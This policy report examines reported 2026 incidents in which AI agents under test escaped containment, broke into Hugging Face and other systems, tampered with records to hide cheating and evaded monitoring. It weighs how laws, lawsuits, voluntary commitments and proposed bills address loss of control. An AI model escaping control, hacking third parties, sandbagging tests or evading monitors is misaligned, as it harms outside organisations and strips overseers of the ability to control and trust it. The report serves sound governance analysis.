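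These incidents are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Suppose that a company has one break-in as serious as this in six months of testing. That single event is compatible with an average rate between about one in 20 years and 11 a year (a 95% confidence interval, assuming a constant rate). The range also assumes that the company noticed every break-in, but outsiders found some of the 2026 activity before OpenAI disclosed it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Anthropic had a similar surprise in the spring, when a researcher received an email from a Mythos model that was not supposed to be able to send one.

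OpenAI calls the July break-in an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure was more than 100 times lower when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. The break-in is therefore a poor guide to what customers will see, but a better one to internal testing, where companies run their newest models with the fewest restrictions.

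These incidents also don't establish that a worse one will follow. In late September Altman said that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe the company had seen, and companies do fix the faults they find. But Görgen reports another OpenAI intrusion in September, weeks after the company announced new safeguards. Hobbhahn expects worse because he thinks that if developers can't contain a model at this level, they will struggle to contain much more powerful ones. That is plausible, but it depends on a forecast about future models and containment, and the incidents are only the starting point for that forecast.

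### Which duties applied

According to Booth, no law required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but Booth reports that an incident counts only if it risks killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or destroying over $1 billion in property. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, argues that companies shouldn't have a choice about disclosure. He says that the version the legislature passed would have covered the incident, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it before the governor signed.

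One provision of California's law comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That might include agents that tamper with records to hide their cheating, but the company is the first to judge whether the risk has risen, and a company that considers the event an outlier will presumably decide that it hasn't.

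The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the reporting rule probably doesn't cover the prototype. It is less clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol is excluded if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe, because the Code of Practice also asks for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches.

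Computer-crime law doesn't depend on whether a model has been released, so it applies more easily to internal testing. But the main US federal statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to do so. Görgen reports that a legal advocacy organisation has sued the company under California's anti-hacking law. The case could test whether a developer is liable for a break-in it did not order.

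| Event | Duty to report under AI law | Computer-crime law | Rule that could have acted earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Apparently not triggered in California; doubtful in the EU | Unauthorised access, but no known human intent | Independent audit of internal testing; permission needed to restart tests |
| SEC and Census Bureau | Not triggered | Weak case, because the information was public | Incident reporting with a low threshold |
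| Department of Education | Not triggered | The attempt failed, and intent is again the problem | Incident reporting, with a duty to tell the target |
| Australian Medicare | Probably not triggered | A matter for Australian law | A deadline for telling the target |

Rules that apply at release would have done little about the July break-in. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype, so even a strict check might never have happened. Booth notes that no law governs the security of internal deployments.

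Incident reporting could have helped if the law had counted the warnings as incidents and set a short deadline. California allows 15 days for most reports. If the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July had been reportable, the report would have been due on 20 July, the day the company worked out the connection by itself. A 24-hour deadline would have produced a report by 6 July, before the tests resumed. Someone at the authority would still have needed to understand it and have the power to keep the tests paused. A licence that required approval to resume testing after a containment failure would have made the pause automatic.

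An auditor with access to OpenAI could have found a gap in its monitoring even earlier, before any agent got out. The employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which OpenAI did not monitor by default. After the break-in, OpenAI let three outside investigators spend a total of six days on its premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that OpenAI had failed to release logs he had requested. OpenAI could decide how much to show the investigators and Congress, whereas a legal right to inspect would take that decision away from the company.

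A low reporting threshold could swamp an authority with trivial reports, since most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by late September involved agents looking up public web pages for routine research tasks. A threshold based on damage avoids this problem but misses nearly everything in the table. A better trigger may be the conduct itself, such as an agent leaving its permitted environment or using credentials nobody gave it. That would have covered the warnings of late May and early July, when no outside company had yet suffered serious damage.

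## What laws and voluntary commitments have achieved so far

The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently triggered no reporting duty under any AI law, but those laws were very new. California's had applied for about six months, the European Union could not yet fine anyone under its law, and New York's had not taken effect. One incident is too little to judge them on. A better test is whether the laws have led companies to do things they would not have done otherwise.

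### Four laws, and one power to stop a model

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its developer trained it with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four duties for the developers of such models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

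The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's moves to postpone other parts of the Act did not change these dates. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power covers the European market and not what a company runs in its own data centres.

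California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law on catastrophic risks from AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish their risk assessments when they release a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance.

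The dangers the framework must address include a model evading its developer's control, if that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The reporting duty is narrower, because a loss of control is reportable as such only if it kills or injures somebody. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those "that actually result in harm".

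SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address risks from internal deployment (the company's own use of its models), including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, the developer must also send a state agency a summary of any assessment of those risks. These may be the law's most useful requirements for preventing loss of control, because they apply before any customer has the model. But the summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether they have changed anything.

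New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, ended up with the same thresholds as California's law. It has a shorter reporting deadline and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is the only one of the three state laws that requires developers to use outside evaluators.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
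|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Signatories of the Code must assess it | Covered if it could cause mass harm | Covered since the final amendments | Covered |
| Outside evaluation | The Code calls for it, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
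| Whistleblower protection | Under a separate EU directive | Yes, for some staff | None in the Act | Yes |
| Power to stop a model | Commission can take it off the market | None | None | None |

The EU's exceptions to outside evaluation are fairly wide. Signatories can skip it if their model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if they cannot find suitable experts.

Whether a law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations affects which developers it covers. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed about fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above the higher one. These are outside estimates, and developers know their own figures better. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat themselves as covered by California's law.

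The penalties differ even more. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A developer that has spent $100 million on a single training run might reasonably treat a $1 million fine as a cost of doing business, although bad publicity or a court order could cost it more.

### The first year of SB 53

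*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November, examines SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. On this view, SB 53 was meant to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better laws later, not to make AI safe by itself. This is a sensible response to the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe.

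Measured against that aim, California's SB 53 has established the trust but lacks most of the verification. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but conclude that the state still has to improve how it evaluates models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Their study is a guide to implementing the law and doesn't measure whether it has reduced risk. Some of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in that question. One writer is now at Anthropic, another works for the state office that receives incident reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

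Critics warned early that California's SB 53 lacked adequate means of verifying compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, warned that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent", while adequate governance would require verified compliance.

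Two newer California laws on AI auditing are meant to help, but slowly. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with the criteria for approving them due in May 2027. An audit can count in a company's favour if it is later sued over harm from its AI, but it doesn't decide the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

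#### What companies changed

The clearest effect of SB 53 so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI have published frameworks to comply with it. Anthropic wrote that the law made mandatory the kind of transparency that it and other developers already practised. If so, the law mainly makes it harder for Anthropic to abandon that practice. Anthropic also said it would keep a separate voluntary policy for going beyond the legal minimum.

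Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the framework OpenAI published in May commits the company to assessing each new model for four risks and giving each risk a tier from one to three. One of them is loss of control, which OpenAI's older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, doesn't assess. The four are also the ones in the EU's Code of Practice, so European rules may have influenced the new framework as much as Californian ones did.

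OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that this broke SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and that the document only explains how its existing practices correspond to regulatory requirements. OpenAI did publish assessments under the older policy, and these rated Astra at the highest level of cyber risk.

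On the reported facts, the watchdog seems to have the stronger argument. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own rules but then requires it to follow them, and a promise to assign tiers is easy to check. But the state could collect at most $3 million for three violations, and only the attorney general can bring the case. The episode also shows a limit of letting companies write their own rules, since a company that gets into trouble for breaking a specific promise has a reason to write vaguer ones next time.

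#### What the state learned about incidents

The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not yet public, and California does not have to publish anonymised annual summaries until 2027. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a reportable incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have accepted his stricter earlier bill.

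In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Such a request can be sincere, as in the race models. The state government has also concluded that the law has gaps. It recommended compulsory outside oversight and wider incident reporting in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, but neither is law yet.

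Even complete incident figures would be hard to interpret. If reported incidents doubled between 2026 and 2027, models might have become more dangerous, companies might be running more of them, or staff might have become better at noticing and reporting trouble. Researchers would ideally compare developers covered by SB 53 with similar ones that aren't, but nearly every American frontier developer is covered. There seems to be no published estimate of whether SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has made a loss of control less likely.

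### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and the testing behind it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and breaking its own internal policies. The state did not need an AI law to sue, because the case rests on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger a community. Unfair competition includes unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle feature in a case like this.

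An OpenAI spokesperson said that California's lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem every major developer has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI told investigators its agents had slipped out of its control during tests more than 80 times, but had voluntarily made only 27 of those cases public, about a third. These figures come from one side in a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have used a different definition when it decided what to publish. Many of the other incidents may also have been trivial. Still, outsiders learned of the larger number because an official opened an investigation and served a subpoena,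 a legal demand for information that carries penalties for refusal.

The subpoena had limits too. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI mostly sent redacted copies of a few dozen messages and material already public, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A court can order a company to hand over more, but that takes time, and the inquiry began only after the harm.

The financial penalty may be small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The total would be far higher if the judge counted misled customers instead. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and a court order to stop them. The order is probably more important than the money because it would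 be the closest thing California has to a power to halt dangerous testing, although the state would have to win the case first.

Four non-profits have gone further and asked for court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They emphasize the developers' own warnings. Anthropic, for instance, told prospective investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Securities law often prompts public warnings like this because it requires companies selling shares to disclose serious risks. These warnings may be more reliable than a safety blog, since misleading investors has legal consequences.

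### Federal testing without a legal duty

The White House briefly considered making developers prove that a model was safe before release. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 had alarmed officials because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, as saying the administration was studying a possible order under which companies would release future models "after they’ve been proven safe".

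Under the executive order that followed in June, companies can choose to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models, also has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Federal approval of a release therefore has no general legal force. A developer that declines the tests, or releases a model after a worrying result, doesn't violate any federal AI law. But the government can apply pressure in other ways, such as its binding June export-control directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may treat a voluntary review as more or less compulsory. Export controls are poorly suited to preventing loss of control, though, because they restrict who can use a model, and an American company can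 lose control of one without any foreigner being involved.

On 29 September, several leading developers signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a voluntary path towards an industry standard and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves some questions unanswered. Wheeler of the Brookings Institution argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that self-regulation isn't enough to make companies decide in the public interest.

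The Super Intelligence Force, another voluntary arrangement, has a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring outside auditors. As of early December the deadline has not passed, so there are no results to judge. Even once hired, an auditor without a legal right to inspect sees only what the contract allows.

Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, agreeing to publish safety frameworks and assess severe risks. In a scorecard cited by CSIS, the Midas Project gave Anthropic a B– for keeping these commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. CSIS also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute both want stricter regulation and may mark harshly. Still, the signatories set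 these standards themselves, and most seem to have met them only in part.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Voluntary arrangements have a better record on access for outside evaluators, where some companies now allow more than any American law in force requires. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

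OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire each agreed the scope of their work with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
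| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What the agreed scope covers |
| What the company can cut | Narrow redactions, with no veto | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

Access like this has already changed how a company behaves. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

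That change, which nobody ordered, bears directly on loss of control and is a more concrete improvement than anything so far traceable to SB 53. But the researchers were there because OpenAI let them in, after an attack that had embarrassed it around the world. A company with more to hide might have refused, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may be tempted to soften its criticism.

A bank can't choose which examiners to admit or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and the supervisor can impose penalties. Anthropic's comparison of METR to bank examiners is fair about METR's access but overstates its authority. METR can warn the public that a system is dangerous, but it can't make Anthropic turn the system off.

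### Protection for people inside

Employees are often the first to know that a company is ignoring its own rules. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected illegality. In New York, legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act.

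A dispute at OpenAI raises the question of who an employee may talk to. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job.

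It isn't clear from the public facts who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, including security flaws that outsiders could exploit, and an employee can mishandle them with good intentions. The researchers also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could be true even if the dismissals were justified.

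As safety researchers, the three may well have been the kind of staff that SB 53 protects. But the law only protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, not to outside evaluators such as METR. Staff may therefore have no special protection for speaking frankly to the evaluators their employers are inviting in. Lawmakers could close this gap by also protecting disclosures to approved evaluators.

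### Whether legal force has made a difference

There is a reasonable case from this record that voluntary commitments are adequate. Companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to. They also agreed voluntarily to the most intrusive outside access, and OpenAI fixed a serious gap in its monitoring without being ordered to. Voluntary standards are also easier to revise when the technology changes, whereas a poor rule can stay in force for years. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accepts this last point but still sees a role for law, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

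The record is less favourable when commitments are awkward to keep. OpenAI wrote a loss-of-control assessment into its framework and then published three releases without one. It disclosed about a third of the incidents it later acknowledged to investigators. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK's AISI for testing, which was voluntary. All of this happened in 2026, when public attention to AI safety was unusually high, so companies may keep their promises less well when attention is lower.

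It is also unclear how voluntary the recent openness was. By the time Anthropic admitted METR's staff in October, California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI, and the governor had ordered officials to consider compulsory audits. Companies often offer a concession when they expect a law to demand a bigger one. The timing doesn't prove that this happened, and embarrassment over the July attack would explain OpenAI's behaviour just as well. But given the timing, nobody can credit these arrangements to goodwill alone or assume they would survive if the threat of legislation disappeared.

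Legal force seems to have made a small difference so far. It turned some existing habits into duties and led at least one company to add loss of control to its official framework. A subpoena also brought out a count of incidents that OpenAI had not volunteered. There is much less evidence that legal force made anyone's models or testing safer. The EU has the strongest powers of the four, but it has been able to use them for only four months.

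The weak results are little evidence of what stricter rules would do, because legislators chose rules that would change little at the companies they covered. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies were already doing became law. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists what California left out of SB 53 after the governor vetoed the earlier bill: safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the ability to shut a model down fully, and penalties tied to the cost of computation.

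## Stricter regimes that have been designed but not adopted

The laws in force mostly require what companies were already doing. By early December 2026, stricter proposals included several bills drafted by members of Congress that would let the federal government stop a dangerous model, and an international agreement designed by researchers to keep anyone from training one. Nobody has tried any of these regimes, so there are no results to evaluate, but their texts show which step in a loss of control each would interrupt and what would have to be true for that to be enough.

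### Three bills that would create a regulator

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating frontier models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who tests the models and whether a developer needs permission to go ahead.

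FRONTIER is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with two co-sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the July version, which has three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report and tell the regulator about serious incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an annual audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor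 licensed by the regulator that can see unredacted records at any time.

The assessor decides whether the developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $50 billion. Yet a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit.

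FRONTIER's reporting duty is better suited to loss of control than California's. It covers any loss of control, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The July version also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a model evading the control of its developer or user among the qualifying causes. The Secretary can issue a 45-day order on a preliminary judgment. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has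 to justify the order.

A developer that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $900 million for a single violation lasting the full 90 days, which would be significant even for a frontier developer. But no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, so if the Commerce Secretary hesitated, the model would keep running.

FRONTIER would probably reduce the risk by exposing small failures and giving one official the power to halt internal testing. It could be sufficient only if somebody recognised the danger in time, and its threshold for action is high. In early July OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over an internal system, but it would have been hard to argue from this that 50 casualties were imminent.

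### A licence, or government testers inside the company

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the checking. They think it would in effect write the Trump administration's informal approach into law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already argued that every AI company should have to accept truly independent monitors within it.

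The advantage of a licence is that uncertainty counts against the developer. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, it stays in use under FRONTIER but unreleased under MONITOR. MONITOR would therefore reduce the risk from models on the market. But approval at release comes too late to prevent a loss of control during internal use, and would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in. Licensing could be enough only if the tests were reliable and the developer also needed permission for internal use.

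The SAFE AI Act would go further on both counts. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and the draft text followed on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

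SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue without proving that anyone at the developer meant to break in, which is the main difficulty under existing computer-crime law.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups said a federal law should at minimum include binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further. They also called for more examination of models before deployment, both inside and outside the company. SAFE comes closest to meeting these demands. FRONTIER lacks the most important one, binding federal safety standards.

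SAFE still relies on tests, and government evaluators are no better equipped than private ones to deal with a model that recognises when it is being tested. But because they are at the company every day, they can also observe how the model behaves in ordinary work, rather than relying on staged scenarios alone. Whether this is enough depends on whether the evaluators have the skill and authority to look where they want, and whether they go on to work for the company.

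### Limits on the growth of capabilities

SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development and with AI systems that improve AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

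A limit on inputs is easy to check, but it doesn't fix how fast capabilities grow. Suppose CAISI let a company double its training computation each year. If the company's methods also became three times as efficient over a year, it could achieve what would have taken six times the computation a year earlier. Limiting capabilities directly would fix the speed, but somebody would have to measure them, and a model that held back in tests could appear to be within the limit when it wasn't. CAISI would probably need both limits, so that a surprising gap between inputs and measured capabilities gave it a reason to investigate.

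SAFE's effectiveness would also depend heavily on who sets the bounds. If companies set their own and CAISI has to accept them, SAFE would have the same weakness as California's law, under which developers write the promises they then have to keep. To avoid this, CAISI would need the power to reject bounds that are too lax.

Of the three bills, SAFE comes closest to the common speed limit in Gan's model of the race. In the model, that limit worked because every lab obeyed it and safety research continued in the meantime. SAFE could not guarantee either condition, and it would not bind a foreign developer that stayed out of the American market.

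The bill's other big problem is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait, given how fast AI is advancing.

Some delay may be justified, because a new regulator has to hire people who understand frontier models and write standards that survive in court, and rushed standards might be bad. But during those 18 months the Secretary would have the power to stop a model and very little information about when to use it, because the evaluators would not yet be in place. Starting incident reports and evaluator access first, and the detailed standards later, would shorten the most dangerous part of the wait. FRONTIER allows only 180 days for its main rules, though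 they cover much less.

As drafted, SAFE would reduce the risk at more stages than either of the other bills. It could be enough only if the tests caught dangerous models before anyone used them, the limits held, nobody stole the weights first, and developers in other countries faced similar rules.

### Narrower proposals and an outright ban

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to start a programme that tests advanced AI systems, including for loss of control. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for doing so. A developer that took part and got a bad result could still release its model, so the bill would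 mostly collect evidence for a later Congress and would reduce the risk only if somebody acted on the results.

The AI Kill Switch Act concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a developer to use that ability if the system can cause catastrophic harm. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies.

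An off switch is a cheap precaution, and it is alarming that a law might be necessary to guarantee one. But it works only on copies the developer controls, and only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. In July, OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any time, but for more than a week nobody there realised the agents were attacking another company. The act could limit the damage from a bounded loss of control, but it would not be enough against a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

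Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the text. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The government could then block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

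*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would make the government argue its case in court. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That seems fair, because the government can already improvise, as it did in June with its export-control directive, and a law that set a demanding test could take that freedom away. But improvised powers are open to abuse, and a company has good reason to want a judge involved. The draft would add regular outside evaluation,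 which could reduce the risk, but the government would find it hard to use the law before an emergency was obvious.

At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do, so a developer could build superintelligence by accident. The ban would not bind anyone outside the United States, but it could be sufficient within the country if the new department also stopped the steps leading up to superintelligence, which in practice would mean limiting computation or automated research.

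| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model, and when | Reach inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July version) | Licensed private assessors, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An emergency order can halt development and internal use |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Regulator; no release without approval | Approval applies to release |
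| SAFE AI | Government evaluators based in the company | Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests before internal use; limits on growth and on automated research |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Department of Energy | No release unless the developer takes part in testing | The ban applies to release |
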